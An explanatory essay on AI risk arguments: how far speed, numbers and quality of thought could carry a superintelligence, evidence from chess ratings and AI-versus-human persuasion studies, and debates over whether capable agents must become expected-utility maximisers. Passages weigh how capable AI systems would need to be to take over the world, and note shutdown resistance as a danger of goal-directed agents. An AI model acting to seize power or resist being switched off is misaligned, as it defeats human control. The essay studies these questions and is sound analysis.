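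At 10,000 times human speed, a mind would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. If it then had to wait a day for the result of an experiment, the wait would be like 27 years for us. Speed therefore helps most where thinking is the bottleneck, as in mathematics. But it would not add insights that the mind could never have had at its ordinary pace, and a dog that thought 10,000 times faster would probably still be unable to prove theorems.

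Numbers help when a problem divides into parts that different workers can tackle separately. A million copies of a good programmer could check a million pieces of software at once, but they would struggle to agree on the design of one. Quality would help with problems we couldn't solve with any amount of time or staff. Its benefit is also the hardest of the three to establish in advance, because the comparison with animals is the main evidence that such problems exist and that a better mind would solve them. Bostrom suggests that an agent with any one of the three advantages could eventually develop the technology to create the others. If so, speed or numbers might be enough to begin with, provided the research depends mostly on thought.

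### From a gap in skill to a gap in results

The Elo system, which chess uses for its ratings, gives a formula for turning a difference in skill into results. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. With a lead of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the stronger player would expect to drop about nine points in the first case and one in the second.

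Magnus Carlsen set the record human chess rating of 2,882 in 2014. According to AI Impacts, the best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 3,558 in July 2020. That 676-point lead gives the engine an expected score of about 0.98 per game against Carlsen at his peak. The figure is approximate because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines. Engines have also improved since 2020.

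A small lead can have a large effect when the outcome depends on a series of contests. A player with a 100-point rating lead has an expected score of only 0.64 per game, but would win a 21-game match about 91 per cent of the time, assuming no draws and the same chances in every game.

A lead matters less when luck plays a large part. Suppose the players decide half their games by tossing a coin. A 400-point lead now gives an expected score of about 0.70 instead of 0.91. Doubling the lead to 800 points raises the score to just under 0.75, and no lead can raise it above 0.75.

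A high share of draws can also show that there is less room for improvement. When the program AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading engine, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo rating points. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding describes these results as clear progress but not an enormous leap. He adds that the version of Stockfish used was a year old and ran on hardware that didn't suit it.

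### Why more thought can stop helping

Some tasks have a known best performance. In noughts and crosses, anyone can work backwards from the finished games and mark each position as a win, a loss or a draw with best play. The empty board is a draw, so a player who makes no mistakes can't lose. Draughts also has a known limit, but reaching it takes much more skill. Machines became superhuman at draughts in 1994 and reached perfect play in 2007. After that, they could still get better at setting traps for imperfect opponents, but not at playing against a perfect one. Chess must also have a limit, since it is a finite game, but nobody has been able to compute what it is.

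The amount of work a problem requires, which computational complexity theory studies, sets another kind of limit. Suppose the work needed to find the best schedule doubles with each extra job. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more jobs in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. An intelligent agent might get around this by finding a shortcut or accepting a schedule that is nearly the best. The limit therefore applies more to exact solutions of the hardest cases than to useful solutions.

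In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow into large forecast errors. If the error doubles every two days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Grace expects that AI probably won't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But an agent can often control a result that it can't predict. For example, someone with a sturdy roof can stay dry indoors without forecasting the rain.

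Thinking also can't replace every experiment. If a research project spends 60 per cent of its time on thought and 40 per cent waiting for results, making the thought instantaneous makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not allow these experiments to scale up rapidly. AI Futures Project replies that the amount of experience a learner needs depends on the learner. Developers have spent two decades on self-driving cars, while some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. Better learners could need fewer experiments, but a trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years would still take five years.

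### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that few real-world cognitive tasks will resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They think the outcome of many other tasks depends so much on chance that even the best possible performer would often be wrong, and that people are already close to this limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

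*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay that disputes their view, cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public. They are about 20 per cent behind "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the institute extrapolates that they will catch up by mid-2027. An AI system has also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, although luck affects who comes first in a single season.

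Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are near a limit that machines could also reach, so models could match superforecasters without refuting the prediction. The crucial evidence will be whether models stop at that level or beat the best teams by a clear margin over many questions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with people recruited online. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours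 on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

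The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each reply. Under the restriction, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. In Bostrom's terms, its lead looks like an advantage in speed, with no sign of one in quality. The set-up may have enlarged that lead, since human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered here.

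In a further experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity willingly and the cost is small. The results therefore don't refute their prediction about self-interest, but they do make it hard to believe that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general.

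Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

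Other fields offer clearer cases of people being far from the limit. *AI is not normal technology* cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. It also cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Neither task depends on fast reactions. Experts can mistake the limit of their own methods for the limit of the task, so a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. These successes make it more plausible that machines could surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but they don't establish it, because people choose which successes to cite and both fields have fairly clear ways to check an answer.

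### Would a large lead be decisive?

An agent that performs better at most tasks would not automatically gain power. Grace notes that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being more intelligent, and that the cleverest people don't run the world. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn a modest premium over people of average IQ, very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. Money, reputation, allies and legal rights also determine who gets their way, and an AI system may start with none of them.

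These comparisons may understate the effects of a much larger lead in intelligence. People of different ability live under the same laws and depend on the same economy, and none of them can copy themselves. *AI is not normal technology* adds that powerful people obtain intelligence by hiring intelligent people. An AI system with money could hire people too, and run other AI systems.

Vinding points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Much of our machinery already runs at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so better engineers could double its efficiency only once or twice. A cleverer population could still invent new machines, but it would have to build them with the factories and energy it already had.

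Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that it has no meaningful lead over them. If the best strategic adviser is a program that anyone can consult, a government that consults it is at little disadvantage against a rival machine. But the human contribution may not last. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess games between teams of a person and a computer, and for years such teams beat computers playing alone. By about 2013, according to *AI is not normal technology*, the human partner had become useless. People who direct AI systems would keep their authority to decide, but they might have nothing to add, and checking the machine's advice would slow them down against a rival that didn't check.

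The amount of intelligence at work matters as well as its level. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. Grace observes that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, was among them, and the work still took that long. She infers that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. She thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

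## Is every system trivially a utility maximiser?

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the claim that capable agents tend to become utility maximisers is empty as people usually state it. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches, which someone could build by connecting a random number generator to some motors. The robot has no aims in any ordinary sense, yet it maximises expected utility for some utility function, as every system does.

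### The construction

Any system's behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history (a full record of what the system observes and does) in which the system acts as it actually does, and 0 to all others. The system then always gets a utility of 1, the highest possible.

Suppose the robot twitches left or right once a second for three seconds, which allows eight histories. If it twitches left, right, right, the utility function gives that history 1 and the other seven 0, so no other series of twitches would have scored as high. The same method works when there are chance events in the surroundings. For a thermostat that heats whenever the room is cold, the function gives 1 to every history in which the heater follows that rule, whatever the weather.

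An agent's choices can fail to fit a utility function only once someone has fixed what counts as an outcome. No utility function over three cities fits Omohundro's driver, whose preferences among them form a loop. But if the options are histories, reaching Palo Alto at noon is a different option from reaching it at three o'clock after a trip round the bay. The driver then never faces the same pair of options twice, so no observer can catch a contradiction, and the choices may simply reflect a liking for driving in circles.

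The claim that capable agents become utility maximisers predicts something only if less capable agents aren't maximisers already. If any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function, a stopped clock is as perfect a maximiser as the best chess program, and no agent can come closer to being one. Maximising in this sense also carries none of the usual dangers. A robot that only twitches won't resist being switched off, and if it breaks down partway through, the function that fits its behaviour assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment.

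Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he thought people probably would build systems that pursue goals. He argued that this prediction rests on facts about what people want from machines, not on the theorem. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that there is still a pressure towards goals. Grace also notes that others had observed before Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

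### Utility over outcomes

The obvious way to stop the claim that an agent maximises utility from being trivial is to let utility depend only on how things turn out. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) proves that this makes the claim non-trivial in a simple setting, where an agent moves between states, each action has one certain result, and only the state at a fixed final time has any value.

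A robot in a house with three rooms, A, B and C, can go to any room at each step but always stays where it is. If staying in A maximises a utility function over rooms, A must be worth at least as much as B or C, since the robot could have gone to either. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must be worth the same. Every way of behaving is then equally good, and the function explains nothing about what the robot does. By contrast, a robot that goes to B from any room and stays there fits an informative function, one in which B has the highest value.

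This restriction therefore rules out behaviour that doesn't favour any end state over another. But it also rules out caring about how an end state comes about. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating, for example, isn't irrational for caring about more than the final position.

The restriction also fails if the description of a state includes a record of everything the robot has done, because every history then ends in a different state and Shah's construction works again. Allowing rewards along the way has the same effect, because someone could reward whatever the robot does each second so heavily that nothing later matters. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes a similar point about utility over short-term outcomes, which is a reason to test whether agents steer towards outcomes that come long after the choices that produce them.

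### Utility over resources

Another option is to name some resources, such as money and energy, and assume that the agent wants more of them. Suppose someone swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, paying £1 each time. They end up with an apple again and £3 less. If only fruit and money count, that is a loss, and an observer can compare how much two agents lose this way per hundred trades. Theorems about exploitation rely on losses of this kind.

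*What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* points out that losing resources can look exactly like spending them. People who eat out every evening have less money each time and are hungry again the next day, but the restaurant hasn't exploited them. An agent that gives its money away would fail this test even if it wanted to give. The assumption is easier to defend in environments where waste harms the agent. An animal that wastes energy may starve, even if it enjoys what it is doing.

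### Goals simpler than the behaviour they explain

A test based on description length avoids having to guess what the agent cares about. An observer counts a system as a maximiser only if stating its goal, plus an instruction to pursue it well, takes less space than describing its behaviour directly. "Win at chess" is three words, while a table of a chess program's moves would be astronomically long. Listing 1,000 random twitches, each left or right, takes 1,000 bits. Shah's utility function for the robot has to contain the same list, and the instruction to maximise it adds more, so the robot does not count as a maximiser.

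*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, makes a similar argument. It grants that everything maximises some utility function, but argues that if an observer finds it useful to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, so whether a borderline system counts as a utility maximiser can depend on the choice of language. Complicated goals also make an agent less likely to count as one. A person with a hundred separate loyalties may act on them very reliably, but the list of loyalties could be nearly as long as a description of what the person does.

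*What do people mean* objects that simplicity has nothing to do with rationality, since someone who wants the most valuable coins is just as rational as someone who wants the largest. This is a good reason not to rank agents by the simplicity of their goals, but we can still ask whether a goal shortens the description of an agent's behaviour.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison of descriptions into a probability. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. A "device", in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with equal odds on the two kinds of explanation and updates them by Bayes' rule:

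P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability of the observed actions over all permitted goals, and D is their average probability over all permitted device rules.

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each permitted goal was to reach one of the balloons, and the triangle could make mistakes in pursuing it at some unknown rate. The device rules determined each move from the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle. There are about 100 trillion such rules.

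| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Near 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Near 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Near 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Near 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

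Each score is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. For the straight path, the unrounded difference between the scores is 6.85, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 (e^6.85) in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by only reacting to walls.

The result for the path that changes direction depends on allowing agents to switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent score rises to 92.1 and the device explanation scores better. An observer who allows too few kinds of goal will therefore miss some agents, but allowing every kind will lead them to classify every system as an agent.

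In a more general version, Orseau and colleagues permit any goal a computer could represent, but halve its starting weight for each extra bit in its description. This makes Shah's function very unlikely from the start. However, a device rule can contain a program that simulates agents, so the device explanation can never fall behind the agent explanation by more than the bits needed to include that program. They suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which weakens this effect.

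### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming the system has a goal than by guessing at random.

Clumsy agents can have goals too, so the method doesn't assume perfect play. For each average utility that a system could achieve, it finds the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to

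e^(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. The method uses whichever β best predicts what the system actually does, and calculates

MEG = average of [log₂ P(action) − log₂(1/n)]

where P(action) is the predicted probability of the action taken and n is the number of options. Negative values of β cover systems that avoid the supposed goal.

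MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction gives its move a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 1/2 is −1, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse moves at random, assuming a goal doesn't improve on guessing, and the score is 0. If it goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, the score is

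0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Ten two-way choices allow up to 10 bits, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

If the goal is unknown, the method searches a family of utility functions and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The triviality problem returns if that family includes functions of the system's own actions, because any system that always responds the same way to the same situation can then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using functions of what the actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal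 little.

They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge and scored agents that played perfectly. The score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded and success was weaker evidence of a goal. When the method searched for a goal instead of being given the true one, the score stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and behaved as if only those squares were the goal. The method can therefore give a high score while identifying the wrong goal.

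### What behaviour leaves hidden

Both measures depend only on behaviour, so they can't distinguish an as-if maximiser from an explicit one. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program. Even without searching future moves, the network plays at a high level by reacting to the position on the board. "It wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights, but that doesn't mean it represents winning or searches for ways to win.

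The measures can also fail to distinguish means from ends. If a mouse's moves affect whether it gets food only through the square it finishes on, MEG will be at least as high for reaching that square as for getting the food.

Behaviour in familiar conditions may not reveal what a system would do elsewhere. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that zaps anything blue its camera detects. In an ordinary room, its goal seems to be to reduce the amount of blue in the world. In a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram, it zaps the hologram repeatedly and ignores the projector. Someone who had seen it only in the ordinary room would have wrongly predicted that it would zap the projector. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the conditions in which a system is observed, and they suggest applying it to the internal states of neural networks as well as their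 behaviour. Their method also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

### A version of the claim that evidence can test

Shah's construction fits a utility function to behaviour that has already happened. Testers can avoid this by fixing a list of outcomes in advance, leaving the system's own actions out of the descriptions, and requiring one utility function to cover all its choices. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and so about 35 trillion (2^45) possible patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these, roughly one in ten million, follow a strict ranking. With three outcomes, six of the eight patterns do, so a system that chose by tossing coins would pass three times out of four. A serious test therefore needs many outcomes. It also needs gambles, because a ranking alone doesn't show that an agent weighs utilities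 by probabilities.

Testers can fit a utility function to some of a system's choices and use it to predict others. The new choices should include the same options reordered, reworded and presented at different times. This fits the view, favoured in *What do people mean*, that a maximiser's preferences should stay consistent over time and under small changes. The utility function also has to predict better than a simple rule such as "always pick the first option".

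The attractor claim then becomes a prediction that, as systems grow more capable, a single utility function, defined over outcomes chosen in advance, will predict a growing share of each system's new choices. This trend should hold for systems built and trained in different ways, and further gains in capability shouldn't reverse it. A flat or falling share would count against the claim, and so would a good fit that testers could get only by redefining the outcomes afterwards. More capable systems also misread fewer questions, so testers need to distinguish steadier preferences from better comprehension. Because a system can answer questions consistently without trying to bring anything about, some tests have to let its actions change its surroundings.

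## Must an agent that avoids sure losses maximise expected utility?

People who expect capable agents to become maximisers usually argue that any other kind of agent will sometimes throw away things it wants. Yudkowsky sets out this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It turns on the idea of a dominated strategy, a course of action that another available course beats in some respect the agent cares about and never falls short of. In numbered steps, the argument is:

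1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, there are situations in which the agent will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't follow dominated strategies, or at least none that people could detect.
3. So, as far as people can tell, a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it maximises expected utility.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital trying to save as many lives as it can. Suppose it spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. No single price per life fits both decisions, and the same money could have saved more people. If the hospital's managers waste no money, their decisions will fit a single price per life, even if they have no price in mind.

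Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he argues that if a machine far cleverer than us makes circular choices only on problems too hard for it, we won't notice them either. Premise 2 is therefore limited to mistakes that people could detect.

### The money pump for cyclic preferences

The simplest support for premise 1 comes from agents with cyclic preferences, like the person who paid to swap fruit in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to an option it prefers. If it starts with C, it trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up $3 poorer.

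An agent that knows about all three offers can avoid the sure loss. It realises that if it accepts A, it will then pay to swap A for C. It prefers B to C, so it stops at B, having paid one dollar for something it wanted more than what it started with.

A trader can take money even from this agent with a different set of offers. Suppose the agent owns A, and the trader offers to go away for $1. If the agent won't pay, the trader will offer B for A. If it refuses B, the trader will offer C for A, and if it refuses C too, it keeps A for nothing. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, so at the offer before that it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. It must therefore choose now between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B. It pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

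Cyclic preferences therefore cause losses even for an agent with foresight, provided it acts on its preferences at every step. But a utility function requires more than acyclic preferences, so premise 1 needs similar arguments for the other axioms.

### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky says his demonstrations only hint at a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. The main theorems start from different assumptions.

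| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences over gambles with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | A utility function represents the preferences |
| Savage | Preferences satisfy a similar list of axioms, with no probabilities given | Probabilities and a utility function together represent the preferences |
| Dutch book | The agent buys and sells bets at prices that match its degrees of belief | Someone can guarantee it a loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability |
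| Complete class (Abraham Wald) | The agent can rank all the possible results of its policies | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Yudkowsky's most elaborate example can be restated as one about a bookmaker who trades tickets that pay $1. The bookmaker sets a price of $0.60 for a ticket on rain and $0.70 for a ticket on the match being cancelled if it rains. The second ticket is refunded if it stays dry. By the rules of probability, a ticket on both rain and a cancellation should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42, but the bookmaker charges $0.20. A customer sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third.

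| What happens | Rain tickets | Cancelled-if-rain tickets | Tickets on both | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | $1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | $1 |

The bookmaker loses in every case. But the theorem constrains only the bookmaker's beliefs, so someone with flawless probabilities could still have cyclic preferences.

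Wald's theorem comes closer to premise 1. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to you in any weather, leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and wearing a hat is worth 2 in rain and 7 in dry weather. Tossing a coin between carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home gives averages of 3 and 8, which beat the hat in both kinds of weather. The hat is also never the best choice, because the umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 40 per cent, leaving it at home is better when the probability is below that, and both beat the hat at exactly 40 per cent. According to the theorem, an option is beaten in every state by another option or a random mix of options exactly when no probabilities would make it best. But the example assumes a number for every result, and someone who couldn't compare dry hair with free hands would have no such numbers.

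### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), rejects premise 1. He points out that none of the theorems usually cited for it states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, where Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats preferences without cycles as if they were a full ranking.

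Several readers objected to the essay's title. One said it was like claiming there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that people may call the results whatever they like, as long as they don't cite them as proof of premise 1. The same reader also objected that hardly anyone thinks every advanced AI will fit a utility function perfectly. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every non-maximiser follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

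Thornley's counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can still choose between two options, because choosing one doesn't require preferring it. Thornley distinguishes incomplete preferences from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, it will prefer either pot once someone adds a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options even when one is slightly improved.

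No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more utility than the album, so the agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar.

### How an agent with gaps can avoid losses

Let A be the egg, A− the same egg with a scratch, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either egg. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have kept the unscratched one. If it decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, this will happen one time in four.

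Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, this agent could have refused either offer without going against any of its preferences. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, an agent that has traded A for B will always refuse A−.

The rule would harm the agent if it ever forced the agent to take an option it liked less than another on offer. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers A to B, so the rule forbids B, but it also prefers B to C. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers A to C as well, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A. The proof therefore requires transitive preferences, advance knowledge of the offers and the ability to reason backwards from them.

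One reader found a flaw in the original rule. Suppose you turn down one lottery ticket for a better one, and the better one loses. Someone then offers you a slightly worse version of the ticket you turned down. Under the rule, you must refuse it and keep your worthless ticket. Thornley amended the rule so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

Sami Petersen formalised the idea later in 2023. He defined a rule for choosing among plans and proved that if an agent with incomplete preferences follows it, the agent could not have done better, given what it knew and valued. The result holds for decision problems of any size, even if the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong. Together with Thornley's argument, it makes a strong case that premise 1 is false for agents that can plan. They don't establish whether training will produce agents that follow such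 a rule.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's essay that premise 1 can be rebuilt. A trader can collect pennies from an agent with cyclic preferences. Where the agent has no preference, the trader will swap the agent's goods in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and the agent has no reason to object. Yudkowsky said that once cycles and gaps in preferences are both ruled out, the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the argument.

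Thornley answered that the agent does have a reason to object, because the last swap would leave it with something worse than it once had, and it can refuse without acting against its preferences. Yudkowsky compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and isn't dominated, but isn't a maximiser. Thornley's example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences over A, A− and B described above.

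Yudkowsky also objected that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from it. This would be a problem for an agent that refused every trade across a gap, but gaps can be narrow. Another reader pointed out that an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana can still be willing to swap the apple for a banana and $10,000.

Others questioned whether gaps matter in practice. One reader challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem very dumb. Another suggested a system that can't feasibly compute a full ranking, one that copies human preferences along with their gaps, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. A third argued that an agent with a single gap hardly differs from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but said that an agent can have any number of gaps without being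 dominated, and that one with many might behave very differently.

His position on transitivity is weaker. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If someone lets it choose between A and C, it may take C. It will then pay a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A, so it ends up with A and two cents less than if it had taken A at the start. An agent that foresees these trades will choose A at the start. But it would also pay a cent for A then to avoid the later offers, although without those offers it might have taken C. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, but noted that the agent still isn't dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that advanced agents will know beforehand which trades they will face. If they don't, this pump works, and we may have reason to expect their preferences to be transitive. The same doubt affects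 his defence of incomplete preferences, because his proof that the rule never conflicts with them also assumes that the agent knows which trades it will face.

### Independence and sticking to a plan

Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.9, and the second requires it to be below 0.9.

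Yudkowsky imagines exploiting these preferences with a switch that has two settings, "$1 million for certain" and "90 per cent chance of $5 million", and starts on the first. A coin is tossed, and the agent gets nothing on heads and the option set on the switch on tails. Before the toss, the agent is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. It prefers the second, so it pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, it is choosing between the certain million and the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. It now prefers the certain million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. It has spent two cents to get the same prize it would have got by leaving the switch alone. If the coin lands heads, it has wasted one cent.

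An agent with foresight knows it would move the switch back, so it never pays the first cent. It loses no money, but it keeps the gamble it liked less before the toss. A "resolute" agent pays the first cent and keeps to its plan after the coin lands tails, even though it would now prefer the certain million. For one cent, it gets the gamble it preferred at the start. Neither agent follows a dominated strategy, so someone who thinks capable agents can be resolute has grounds to reject premise 1 for independence too.

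The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. His argument for completeness relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up. As Thornley reconstructs the argument, an agent choosing between B and A− does nothing irrational by taking A−, since it has no preference between them. But the sequence of swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be the first swap. An agent that could keep A should therefore never move to a choice between B and A−. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a money pump in which incomplete preferences force the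 agent into a loss.

One reader found the requirement hard to accept. Suppose you have no preference between an apple and a banana. You can take the banana now or go on to choose between the apple and a slightly bruised banana. By Gustafsson's reasoning, you should take the banana now, in case you later pick the bruised one. But you could go on and pick the apple instead.

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rational agents ought to do, while premise 1 is about what non-maximisers will do. Separability would support that premise only if it correctly predicted how advanced systems behave, and it doesn't for any system that follows Thornley's rule. Capable agents may also have a more general reason to keep to their plans. In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if he expects her to pay him once they reach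 town. By then she will have nothing to gain from paying, so if she can't commit herself to it, and the driver can tell, he will leave her behind.

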